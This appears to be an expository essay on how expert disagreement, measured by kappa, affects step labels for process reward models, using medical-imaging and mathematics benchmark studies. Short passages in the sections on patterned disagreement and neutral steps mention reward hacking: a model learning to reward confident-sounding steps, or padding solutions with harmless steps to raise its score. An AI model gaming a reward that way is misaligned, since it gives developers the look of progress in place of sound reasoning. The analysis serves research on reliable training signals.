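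Radiologists show a similar pattern. Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, report a κ of 0.364 for three readers' final assessments of breast lesions. All three flagged roughly nine in ten of the cancers, but the share of benign lesions they correctly cleared varied much more, at 52%, 67% and 80%.

Kappa can be low even when raters use the same cut-off, if the underlying quality comes in degrees. Kraemer considers a measurement with a reliability of 0.70, usually good enough for a quantitative test. Splitting it into "yes" and "no" gives a κ of at most 0.494, because cases near the cut-off can fall on different sides of it in different readings. The soundness of a reasoning step is plausibly a matter of degree too. If so, most of the disagreement will be about borderline steps, where a wrong label does less harm than on a clear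 blunder.

The derivation fails if there is no fact for the label to match, as may be true of some skin patterns and of whether a valid shortcut counts as good reasoning. If the experts mean different things by the label, π and J are undefined, and so is the error rate. Kappa still measures how well one expert's opinion predicts another's.

Having each expert label the same steps twice helps to show why experts disagree. *Consistency is Key*, a 2023 study of label variation, recommends this check, but researchers who work with language data rarely report it. An expert who changes labels the second time was probably unsure. Two experts who each repeat their labels and still disagree probably hold different standards, and averaging their labels would hide a choice that the developer ought to make.

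### When the difficulty is uneven

So far we have assumed that every step is equally hard to judge. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) instead assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and choose between the two labels with equal probability on hard ones. If the two labels are equally common among both easy and hard items, κ is approximately the share of easy items.

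In their example, two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and κ is 0.8. About 800 items are easy and 200 are hard. The annotators guess on the hard items, disagreeing on 100 and agreeing by luck on the other 100, so about 11% of the agreed labels are coin flips. With sampling error, the share could be as high as 13.8%. For 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the agreed labels are coin flips, the annotators could disagree on at most 33 items, which corresponds to a κ of 0.93.

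The same kappa can therefore fit very different amounts of error. If the hard items have right answers, half of the coin flips are wrong.

| With κ = 0.8 and balanced labels | All items equally hard | Easy items and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's labels that are wrong | 5.3% | 10% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Keeping only the labels on which two experts agree removes nearly all the errors in the first column but only about half of those in the second. More raters help in both cases. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe five annotators who all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, even though their κ is only about 0.64. At most 5% of those 660 labels are likely to be random guesses, because five people guessing at random seldom all choose the same label.

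These two models give the lowest and highest average error rates for a given kappa, assuming balanced labels, symmetric errors and raters who do no worse than chance on any step. The rate is lowest, at (1 − √κ)/2, when all steps are equally hard, and highest, at (1 − κ)/2, when raters err only on steps where they guess at random. For the kappas of 0.04, 0.25, 0.46 and 0.69 in the earlier table, the upper limits are 48%, 37.5%, 27% and 15.5%. The single figures in that table are therefore the lower limits, and steps that mislead most experts can push the true rate above the upper limits.

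Reading κ as the share of easy items assumes that raters guess "correct" on hard items as often as they say it on easy ones. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, tested this assumption with a pathologist who judged 70 prostate biopsies three times. κ was 0.79, but a model that estimated the guessing rate separately fitted better and put the share of consistent judgments at 0.65, with a standard error of 0.20.

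### Random and patterned disagreement

The form of label errors can matter more for training than their number. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one observable feature and one of five labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate human coders at every level of κ from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

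When the coders' errors were random, the network did well even at very low kappas, because random errors have no pattern for it to learn. Its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it often gave the correct label where the coder had made an error.

In the second version, the coders overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and when κ was low, it scored better against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, scores were inflated only below a κ of about 0.55. When it predicted the label weakly, they could be inflated even above 0.8, the level the field accepted as safe.

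A PRM faces the same risk. If labellers accept any step that sounds confident, the PRM can learn to reward confidence, and this will look like accuracy when the PRM is tested on labels from the same people. Reidsma and Carletta studied classifiers, but the consequences are likely to be worse in reinforcement learning, because consistent labelling errors leave more room for reward hacking than random ones do.

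Real disagreements are seldom purely random. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman expect hard items to cluster because certain combinations of features make an item hard. They cite a finding that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator than with another. They also report that hard items in the training data can make one common learning algorithm keep making mistakes on easy ones, however large the data set grows.

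Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing for patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and checking whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This test cannot work when the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", because on a disputed step one label is always the opposite of the other. A developer can instead count the disagreements in each direction. For "certain" multiple sclerosis, the Winnipeg neurologist alone chose the label 46 times and the New Orleans neurologist alone 6 times, whereas random errors by equally strict raters would have split about evenly. An even split is less conclusive, since two raters can be equally strict overall and still differ over particular kinds of step. Comparing raters also cannot expose a habit they all share, because it never produces a disagreement.

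## Medical features that experts see differently

The basal cell carcinoma study by Silva-Clavería and colleagues shows several of these kinds of disagreement within one panel. Family doctors in the Seville area photographed skin lesions with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and sent the images to a hospital. Four dermatologists independently marked 204 of these images for seven patterns. Six suggest the cancer, and the seventh, a pigment network, is evidence against it.

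The dermatologists agreed almost perfectly on the diagnosis, but their agreement on the patterns varied widely. The paper's abstract gives a kappa of 0.990 for the diagnosis, while its results section gives 0.9079. The lower figure is probably right, since the average over pairs of dermatologists was 0.9075.

| Pattern | Images with it, according to dermatologist 1 | κ, all four | Average κ among dermatologists 1 to 3 | Average κ of dermatologist 4 with the others |
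|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching vessels | 102 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Ulceration | 72 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Blue-grey ovoid nests | 63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Blue-grey globules | 33 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Maple leaf | 28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Spoke-wheel | 12 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Pigment network | 16 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The last two columns are averages of the published kappas for each pair. Pigment network has the lowest kappa for the whole panel, yet dermatologists 1 to 3 agreed on it fairly well. Nearly all the disagreement involves dermatologist 4, who may have used a different definition, so talking to that dermatologist might settle most of it. A conversation with one person would not settle the disagreement over the spoke-wheel pattern, where no pair had a kappa above 0.43.

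On ovoid nests, dermatologist 4 agreed with the other three raters slightly better than those three agreed with one another, so this rater was not simply careless. The patterns have no ground truth, so being outnumbered does not prove that dermatologist 4 was wrong.

### Which diagnoses a biopsy checked

Doctors took biopsies from only 91 of the 204 lesions. All four dermatologists had called each of these a basal cell carcinoma, and the laboratory confirmed 88. The other three are shared mistakes, which kappa cannot detect.

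Selective biopsy is a bigger limitation than those three errors. The laboratory tested only lesions that no dermatologist had cleared, so the study cannot show how many cancers the panel missed. The dermatologists also agreed on the diagnosis of every lesion tested, so the biopsies never settled a disagreement about it. For the other 113 lesions, the diagnosis is an expert opinion, though usually a unanimous one.

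If a developer based the outcome reward on the dermatologists' diagnoses, a model that correctly found a cancer they had all missed would be marked wrong. Using only the biopsied lesions would be worse, because a model that always answered "carcinoma" would be right 88 times out of 91. A diagnosis that a laboratory could check remains unchecked until somebody does the test, and doctors have little reason to biopsy a lesion that they all consider harmless.

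### How the choice of expert changed the network

Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained the same neural network twice on another 1,230 images, once with dermatologist 1's labels and once with a consensus of all four dermatologists. They calculated the consensus with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. Matas and colleagues later based their diagnostic tool on a four-dermatologist consensus too.

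The two networks listed identical patterns for 55.5% of the test images. They differed on one pattern in 31.7% and on two or more in nearly 13%. (The published counts add up to 180 images, not 204.) Some of this difference may come from randomness in training rather than from the labels. Comparing two networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points would help measure that effect, but the study compares only one network of each kind.

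The direction of the differences is stronger evidence. The networks disagreed about ovoid nests on 34 images, and only the consensus-trained network detected the pattern in 28 of them, a split unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). For branching vessels, the split was 17 to 7. Silva-Clavería and colleagues also treat this as a real difference, although its p-value of 0.066 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

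The networks did not disagree most on the patterns with the lowest kappas. They differed on only four images for the spoke-wheel pattern, which is rare. A disputed label for a common feature can change a model's output much more often than an even more disputed label for a rare one.

The AI tool was 96.7% accurate at separating carcinomas from other lesions and 82% accurate at identifying the patterns. The 82% measures only agreement with the dermatologists' labels, so a network that identified the patterns more accurately than the dermatologists could still score lower.

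### Features in other medical images

*Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) measured how well five observers agreed on 22 features in 200 images, mostly of melanomas and moles. Silva-Clavería and colleagues cite it for a range of 0.04 to 0.46, but its table runs from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. Agreement was low on some recently described signs, such as blue-black pigmentation at 0.18. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues considered this sign well defined but thought that agreement on it might be too low for clinical use.

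In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, 2013), two radiologists with at least ten years' experience used standard terms to describe 245 breast lesions on ultrasound, then did so again two months later. Repeating the readings made it possible to measure how well each radiologist agreed with their own earlier descriptions, as well as with the other radiologist's.

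| Feature | κ between the radiologists | Radiologist 1, first and second reading | Radiologist 2, first and second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Boundary | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Echoes behind the mass | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Echo pattern | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Margin | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Final category of suspicion | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

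Each radiologist was much more consistent with themselves than with the other, so much of the gap probably comes from different standards. A model trained on either radiologist's labels could learn a fairly stable rule for margins, but the two rules would differ.

However, memory may account for part of the radiologists' consistency. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues (2015) had one observer read images of 264 breast masses three times. Agreement between two readings was 0.77 when they were one month apart, 0.66 at two months and 0.56 at three. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the observer remembered some earlier answers after the shorter gaps.

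Sultan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this inconsistency harmed a computer's diagnosis. Biopsies had shown that 85 of the masses were malignant and 179 benign. For each reading, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability of cancer from the recorded features, always testing it on a mass left out of the training. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malignant mass gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Kappas for individual features ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, but the AUCs were all between 0.772 and 0.817, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

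Because the classifier was retrained for each reading, it could give less weight to a term that the observer had begun to use more freely. Its diagnoses were checked against biopsy results, so testing against the observer's own labels cannot explain its stable performance. The study did not test a classifier trained on one reading and applied to another, and with only one observer it cannot show what happens when several experts' labels are mixed. Still, it suggests that inconsistent features need not make diagnoses much less accurate. They are a bigger problem when the aim is a sound explanation, because the recorded boundary of the same mass could change from one month to the next.

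Agreement was lowest in a study of the pancreas. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Readers in Contrast-Enhanced Harmonic Imaging Endoscopic Ultrasound Interpretation* (Podină, Gruionu and colleagues, 2026), nine doctors watched ultrasound videos of 118 pancreatic masses, recorded after an injection of contrast agent. One task was to classify the "washout", or how the agent left the mass. Kappa was 0.036 for all nine doctors and −0.217 for the three most experienced, which is worse than chance. One of these three mostly chose "no washout", while the other two mostly chose "progressive washout".

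An extreme example shows how this makes kappa negative. Suppose two readers always answer "progressive" and a third always answers "none". Average agreement across the three pairs of readers is 1/3. Two thirds of all the answers are "progressive" and one third are "none", so chance agreement is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Kappa is therefore (1/3 − 5/9)/(1 − 5/9) = −0.5, even though each reader is consistent. The formula that links kappa to an error rate cannot give a negative value, so a clearly negative kappa is a sign that the formula's assumptions have failed.

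The doctors also disagreed about the diagnosis, with a kappa of 0.322 overall and 0.389 among the experts. But an outcome reward's reliability depends on the test rather than on expert agreement, and Podină and colleagues had a tissue diagnosis for every mass, so a developer could compute a sound reward for all 118. The skin study, in contrast, had near-perfect agreement on the diagnosis but no biopsy for more than half of the lesions.

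A dedicated AI system in the same study replaced the disputed term with measurements of how the brightness of each mass rose and fell. It identified the most common pancreatic cancer with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the experts. This shows that a developer can sometimes replace a disputed label with a measurement. It doesn't show how much measuring washout helped, because washout was only one of several quantities the system used, and Podină and colleagues had excluded videos unsuitable for these measurements.

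Radiologists can also agree well on features. In *A scoring model for differentiating gastric calcifying fibrous tumors* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists described small stomach tumours on the CT scans of 85 patients. Their kappas ranged from 0.691 for whether the tumour brightened evenly to 0.864 for whether it grew into or out of the stomach. Yin and colleagues had defined several features numerically. For instance, a tumour counted as growing inwards if more than 95% of it lay inside the stomach cavity.

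Numerical definitions do not fully explain the high agreement. The radiologists' kappa was 0.821 for whether the margin was smooth or lobulated, which had no numerical threshold, but only 0.691 for even brightening, which had one. Kappa could not be calculated for five features, including bleeding and ulceration, because they did not vary between patients. Despite the high agreement, a score based on the most useful features separated the two kinds of tumour with an AUC of only 0.822.

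### Disagreement about written reasoning

A reasoning model's steps are more like a doctor's written argument than a list of visible signs. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes 194 test cases built from real emergency-room notes. Each case lists three to five possible diagnoses and then introduces new evidence, such as a laboratory result, in stages. At each stage, two emergency physicians independently scored how much the evidence should change belief in a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A third physician settled disagreements.

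The two physicians gave the same score 52.6% of the time. This would correspond to a kappa of 0.41 if both had used the five scores equally often, and a lower kappa if both had favoured the same few scores. Exact agreement is a harsh measure because +1 against +2 counts as just as much of a disagreement as −2 against +2. The physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.766. Mehandru and colleagues cite a comparable study in which physicians agreed exactly on 54% of their scores, with a kappa of 0.51.

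In one example from the benchmark, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis but changed its intermediate estimates in a different direction from the physicians. Those estimates are judged against scores on which two physicians often disagreed before a third was consulted. A training reward based on exact scores would penalise both a reversed direction and a one-point difference, although the reversal is more serious.

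Mehandru and colleagues also gave models the physicians' written reasons for each score. With these reasons, GPT-5.2 Thinking put the right diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. The physicians' consensus also determined which diagnosis counted as right, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what its judges thought. Any remaining gain might suggest that expert steps improve answers even when experts dispute them.

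Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark for medical PRMs. It contains 113,910 step labels for 6,500 test questions, plus additional training questions, and pairs each sound solution with an altered one. In one altered solution, step 5 contains an invented blood-test result and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct. The labels went through four stages.

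1. Language models inserted errors into sound solutions, and a text comparison recorded which steps had changed.
2. A physician judged the original reasoning and the proposed error labels, and corrected them where necessary.
3. A checker, nearly always a different physician, reviewed the result. Checkers made corrections in 17.1% of records.
4. Three language models voted on the physicians' corrections. If fewer than two supported a correction, the researchers dropped the case.

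Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals found errors in the original reasoning in 12.2% of records. The rate was 17.7% for reasoning written by experts but only 5.3% for reasoning generated by language models.

The final stage removed 1,600 of 14,981 cases, or about 11%. Some of the corrections in those cases may have been mistaken, but the vote also removed cases in which a physician and the models disagreed. The remaining labels are therefore probably less disputed than medical reasoning in general.

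### Whether the suggested labels raised the agreement

To measure agreement, Zheng, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 of the cases with expert-written reasoning to two physicians each. The physicians' labels matched on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, and kappa was 0.69. But both physicians saw the same proposed labels, and any label a physician accepted counted as their own.

Under this procedure, two physicians can disagree about a step only if exactly one of them changes the proposed label, which happened on 15.3% of steps. If neither had changed any labels, kappa would have been 1 even if they hadn't read the cases.

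The effect on kappa depends on how many labels the physicians accepted without checking. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 50.5%. If both physicians had accepted the same half of the labels unread, they would have agreed on only 69.4% of the steps they did check, for a kappa of about 0.38 instead of 0.69. In the simplest model, this raises the error rate on those steps from 8.5% to 19%. If they had accepted only a fifth of the labels unread, kappa for the checked steps would have been about 0.61.

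The physicians corrected some of the proposed labels rather than approving them all. The labels were also informative, because the researchers knew where the models had altered the text. Two careful physicians could therefore agree because both saw that a label was right. So 0.69 is probably too high an estimate of how well physicians would agree without suggestions, but the existing figures are not enough to tell by how much. A direct test would have new physicians label some of the same steps without seeing the proposals.

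The inserted errors may also be easier to agree on than a model's natural mistakes, so the kappa of 0.69 may not hold for ordinary rollouts. Under the benchmark's rules, 97.3% of the altered test solutions have errors graded "major" or "critical".

### What physician review added

Zheng, Wang and colleagues also trained PRMs with and without the physicians' corrections, using three random seeds for each version. These are the average results.

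| Measure | With physician review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps detected | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Correct steps accepted, in altered solutions | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| First error located exactly | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| Sound solutions with at least one false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Review raised the PRM's detection rate for wrong steps by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on sound solutions by more than half. In the altered solutions, however, the PRM also rejected slightly more correct steps, so Youden's index for those solutions rose less than the detection rate did, from about 0.66 to 0.71.

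The test labels went through the same review as the training labels, so part of the gain may come from the PRM learning the reviewers' habits. The experiment is good evidence that reviewing the training labels makes a PRM agree better with reviewed labels, but weaker evidence that it helps the PRM find errors that other physicians would recognise.

The PRM improved final answers only slightly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues used it to choose among 64 solutions to each medical exam question, with three models and two sets of questions. Picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than a majority vote in five of the six comparisons. Weighting each vote by the PRM's score beat the unweighted vote in all six, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points.

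### Why experts can agree on a disease but not on its signs

Dermatologists often need only some of the available signs to make a diagnosis. Suppose a carcinoma shows three patterns, any one of which is enough to diagnose it, and each dermatologist independently notices each pattern 70% of the time. A dermatologist then sees at least one pattern in 97% of such cases (1 − 0.3³). But two dermatologists agree about any one pattern only 58% of the time, and they list exactly the same patterns in just 20% of cases (0.58³).

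Silva-Clavería and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with the spoke-wheel, which often appears alongside other patterns. Once dermatologists have found a clear sign of carcinoma, they may overlook subtler ones that aren't needed for the diagnosis. In that case, a missing label does not always mean that the expert looked for the pattern and judged it absent. A process reward that assumed it did would penalize a model for correctly naming a pattern the expert had overlooked. Rewarding the model for naming at least one valid sign would avoid much of this problem.

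Experts can disagree about a rare sign without this affecting many diagnoses. The spoke-wheel sign's low kappa is partly due to its rarity, and even if every label for it were wrong, most of the 204 diagnoses would be unaffected. A rare sign may still decide the diagnosis for the few patients who have it, so its overall effect on accuracy is a poor measure of its medical importance.

Experts also disagree when the labels draw finer distinctions than the diagnosis requires. Elverici and colleagues' radiologists had five terms for the margin of a breast mass, four of which were suspicious. Two radiologists could choose different terms from those four and still agree that the mass needed attention. An earlier study they cite offered only two options, circumscribed or not, and reported a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.33 in their own study. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues' observers likewise agreed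 more on whether a skin lesion's structure was asymmetrical (0.49) than on how many axes of asymmetry it had (0.36).

A developer can merge such categories before training if the distinction between them isn't useful. Merging does not help when experts give the same word different meanings, as with washout. Those experts need a shared definition or a measurement. Otherwise, the process reward depends on which expert supplied the labels.

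## Disputed steps in mathematics and code

Mathematicians disagree about which steps of a solution are faulty, even though the validity of a line of algebra, perhaps unlike the presence of washout in a pancreatic mass, doesn't depend on who judges it. Published data sets often understate this disagreement because researchers settle or discard disputed cases before releasing the labels.

### Three labels and an entrance test

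The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues gathered to train the PRM described earlier. They told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method.

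In a small first phase, labellers compared several possible next steps at each point of a solution. This produced about 40,000 labels, but solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. In the main phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step, so they didn't have to decide how to label the steps after an error.

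To join the main phase, each candidate had to label 30 questions and match the researchers' existing labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

The 75% is a minimum for each labeller, so it doesn't give an error rate for the data. It is also imprecise, because the test has only 30 questions. If each question counts once, a candidate who would match the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a 28% chance of passing. The test also favours people who share the researchers' standards. This makes the labels more consistent, but the test cannot reveal a mistake in those standards.

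### How discarding hides disagreement

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to identify the first error in each solution or report that there was none. Three experts judged each solution at first. If they did not all agree, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. The experts had reference solutions because they had hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem themselves.

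| Problem set | Flawed solutions: first three experts agreed | Flawed solutions: five experts needed | Sound solutions: first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions partly because they have to choose the same step, whereas there is only one way to call a solution sound. More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed five experts, two of whom gave a different answer from the published label.

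All these percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. Across the four sets, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the retained solutions, or about 46% when the discarded ones are included.

The voting rule also retains some solutions on which experts are evenly split. Suppose half of all experts would call a solution sound and the other half would say that step 4 is wrong. Among any five experts, at least three must then give the same answer, so the researchers never discard this solution. They publish whichever answer happens to get three votes. They can discard a solution only if the experts give at least three different answers.

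A ProcessBench record gives one number for the first faulty step but no vote count, so a label that won three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. ProcessBench retains only solutions on which experts reached a majority, so an error rate estimated from their agreement on those solutions would probably be too low for ordinary rollouts. A PRM's score on ProcessBench likewise mostly shows how well it handles solutions on which experts can reach a majority.

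### Proofs that take hours to grade

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Each solution went through a first grading and three rounds of review. The first grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, and the longest solution took up to four hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators judged 42% of the 1,860 steps incorrect. The checking probably improved the final labels, but they don't show how often the annotators disagreed during grading and review.

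*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement rate, although for whole proofs rather than individual steps. Its 13 judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently and are as likely to pass an incorrect proof as to fail a correct one, each is wrong about 5% of the time.

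About 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct. If the double-graded proofs have the same mix, chance agreement is about 51% and κ is about 0.80. Agreement on individual steps could be much lower, because two judges who reject a proof for different reasons still count as agreeing.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and better instructions could not have prevented these disagreements. The 5% figure does not include any errors that both judges overlooked.

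Judges who award partial credit disagree more often, but usually only slightly. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to an American olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76.

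On research-level problems, graders agree much more often about the answer than about the logic. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but they agreed on whether the solution contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at least 50% if both graders say "yes" at the same rate, so κ can be at most 0.33 for incorrect logic and 0.87 for the end result. The dermatologists similarly agreed more about a diagnosis than about the signs that support it.

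### Thin evidence from code

Researchers have published little about how well people agree on individual steps of reasoning about code. The closest large study covers agents, which are models that use tools such as web search and a command line. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The experts gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps (κ = 0.767).

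The experts could see official solutions and labels from three language models. The final labels matched each model's labels 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the experts did not copy any one model. As in MedPRMBench, the shared suggestions could still have raised κ.

Raw agreement percentages and kappas are not interchangeable, as a different study of agents shows. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers checked diagrams of how faults spread through software systems. They agreed on 97.4% of their decisions, more than the experts in AgentProcessBench, but their κ was lower, at 0.59. Each reviewer accepted nearly 97% of what they saw, so they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance. The published figures for AgentProcessBench imply chance agreement of about 53%.

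Several teams have asked annotators to find the step that caused an agent to fail. In *TrajAudit* (2026), kappa for the earliest decisive error was 0.78. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for several kinds of label on 1,184 failed runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels that both annotators checked. For multi-agent systems, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step. In an earlier study of such systems, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

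These annotators all knew that the run had failed and were looking for a cause. Their agreement may not carry over to successful runs, where a training reward also has to distinguish sound steps from faulty ones.

Other studies measured agreement on broader judgments. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.91 and 0.95 for whether a model's reasoning about a program was correct as a whole. The three annotators had written the guidelines together, which probably raised their agreement. *ReCode* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.769 for judgments of the reasoning behind programs, after an automatic check had removed examples in which the code did not match the reasoning. For code review, *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports kappas of 0.61 to 0.76 between people classifying types of change, and 0.56 to 0.63 between people choosing the better of two reviews.

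Annotators seem to agree more on what an agent did than on why. Two reviewers in *CUA-SWE* (2026) labelled the same 32 runs of agents that repair software with a visual interface. They always agreed on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on the screen, but agreed less often on how it interpreted and diagnosed the problem. None of these studies measures whether experts who see no suggestions agree on whether each step in a model's reasoning about a program is correct.

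### Why competent people label the same step differently

Some disagreements arise before anyone judges the mathematics, because models divide their solutions differently. Some start a new paragraph for each line, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide every ProcessBench solution into logically complete steps before the experts saw it. For agents, a step could be a message, a tool call or a task passed to another agent. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, point out that ordinary text-labelling tools do not represent any of these.

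How solutions are divided into steps also affects kappa, because it changes how common errors are. If one in every 20 short steps is wrong, markers who are 90% accurate have a kappa of 0.25, as calculated earlier. If the developer merges each set of 20 steps into four long ones, one in four of the steps is wrong, and kappa rises to 0.57 if the markers stay equally accurate. Dividing the solutions before labelling starts can prevent disputes over where steps begin, but kappas from data sets divided differently are not comparable.

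Experts also differ over how much detail a proof needs. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences of numbers spread out. The annotators objected that it had omitted a case and not specified the estimate it was using. The missing case is a clear gap, but a more lenient grader might have accepted the unspecified estimate. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which omissions to tolerate, to keep them from grading too strictly. Whether a proof with a small gap passes could therefore depend on the grading instructions.

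A finer scale makes this choice less drastic. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives a fundamental logical failure 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition 0.9, whereas a yes-or-no label might treat both as failures. Graders still disagree to some extent even with a detailed marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) attributes small differences in partial credit to the ambiguity of proofs in ordinary language and to graders' subjective judgment.

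A step can also be correct without being useful. PRM800K labels such steps neutral, and Fan and colleagues use their own neutral label for sensible actions that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Developers who reduce the three labels to two have to decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) avoids this choice by recording separately whether a step is free of errors and whether it also contributes well to the solution.

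Counting neutral steps as positive or negative made little difference when Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) to choose among solutions. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative. The difference could be larger in reinforcement learning, because if every harmless step adds to the reward, a model can raise its score by writing more of them.

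Labelling rules conflict most clearly on steps that follow an error. Suppose step 3 of a solution finds x = 2 when the right value is 3. Step 4 does valid algebra with the wrong value, and step 5 states a correct fact that doesn't depend on x.

| Whose rule | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | incorrect | incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues, main phase | no label | no label |
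| Zheng and colleagues | no label | no label |
| Pandit and colleagues | incorrect | correct |
| Fan and colleagues, applied to mathematics | incorrect | correct or neutral |

Markers who agree about the mathematics can still produce very different process rewards if they use different rules for labeling steps. For example, a ten-step solution might make its only new mistake in step 3, with every later step relying on it. A marker who judged each step by its own logic would accept nine of the ten. Under the rule that Pandit and colleagues use, only the first two are correct. If the process reward is the share of correct steps, it is 0.9 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

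### What more effort would settle

More time and more reviewers help most with overlooked errors, because an expert who sees the mistake will usually accept that it is one. They help much less with disputes about rigour, usefulness or how to label the steps after an error. Two experts who understand a step can still label it differently if nobody has told them which rule to follow. A written rule can settle most of these disputes before labelling begins, but the developer still has to check whether the rule rewards the behaviour training is meant to produce.

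In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for the first error in each solution to a set of science and logic problems. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their labels or argue back, for up to two rounds. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of all solutions, mainly those without a majority label and those with a wrong answer but no identified error. After discussion, the annotators were unanimous on 76.4% of the retained solutions. This published total may be slightly too low, because the nine subjects are nearly equal in size and their unanimity rates average 81%.

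Some disagreement therefore remained after the annotators had explained their reasoning. The agreement they reached is also weaker evidence than independent agreement, since an annotator may defer to a confident colleague without being convinced.

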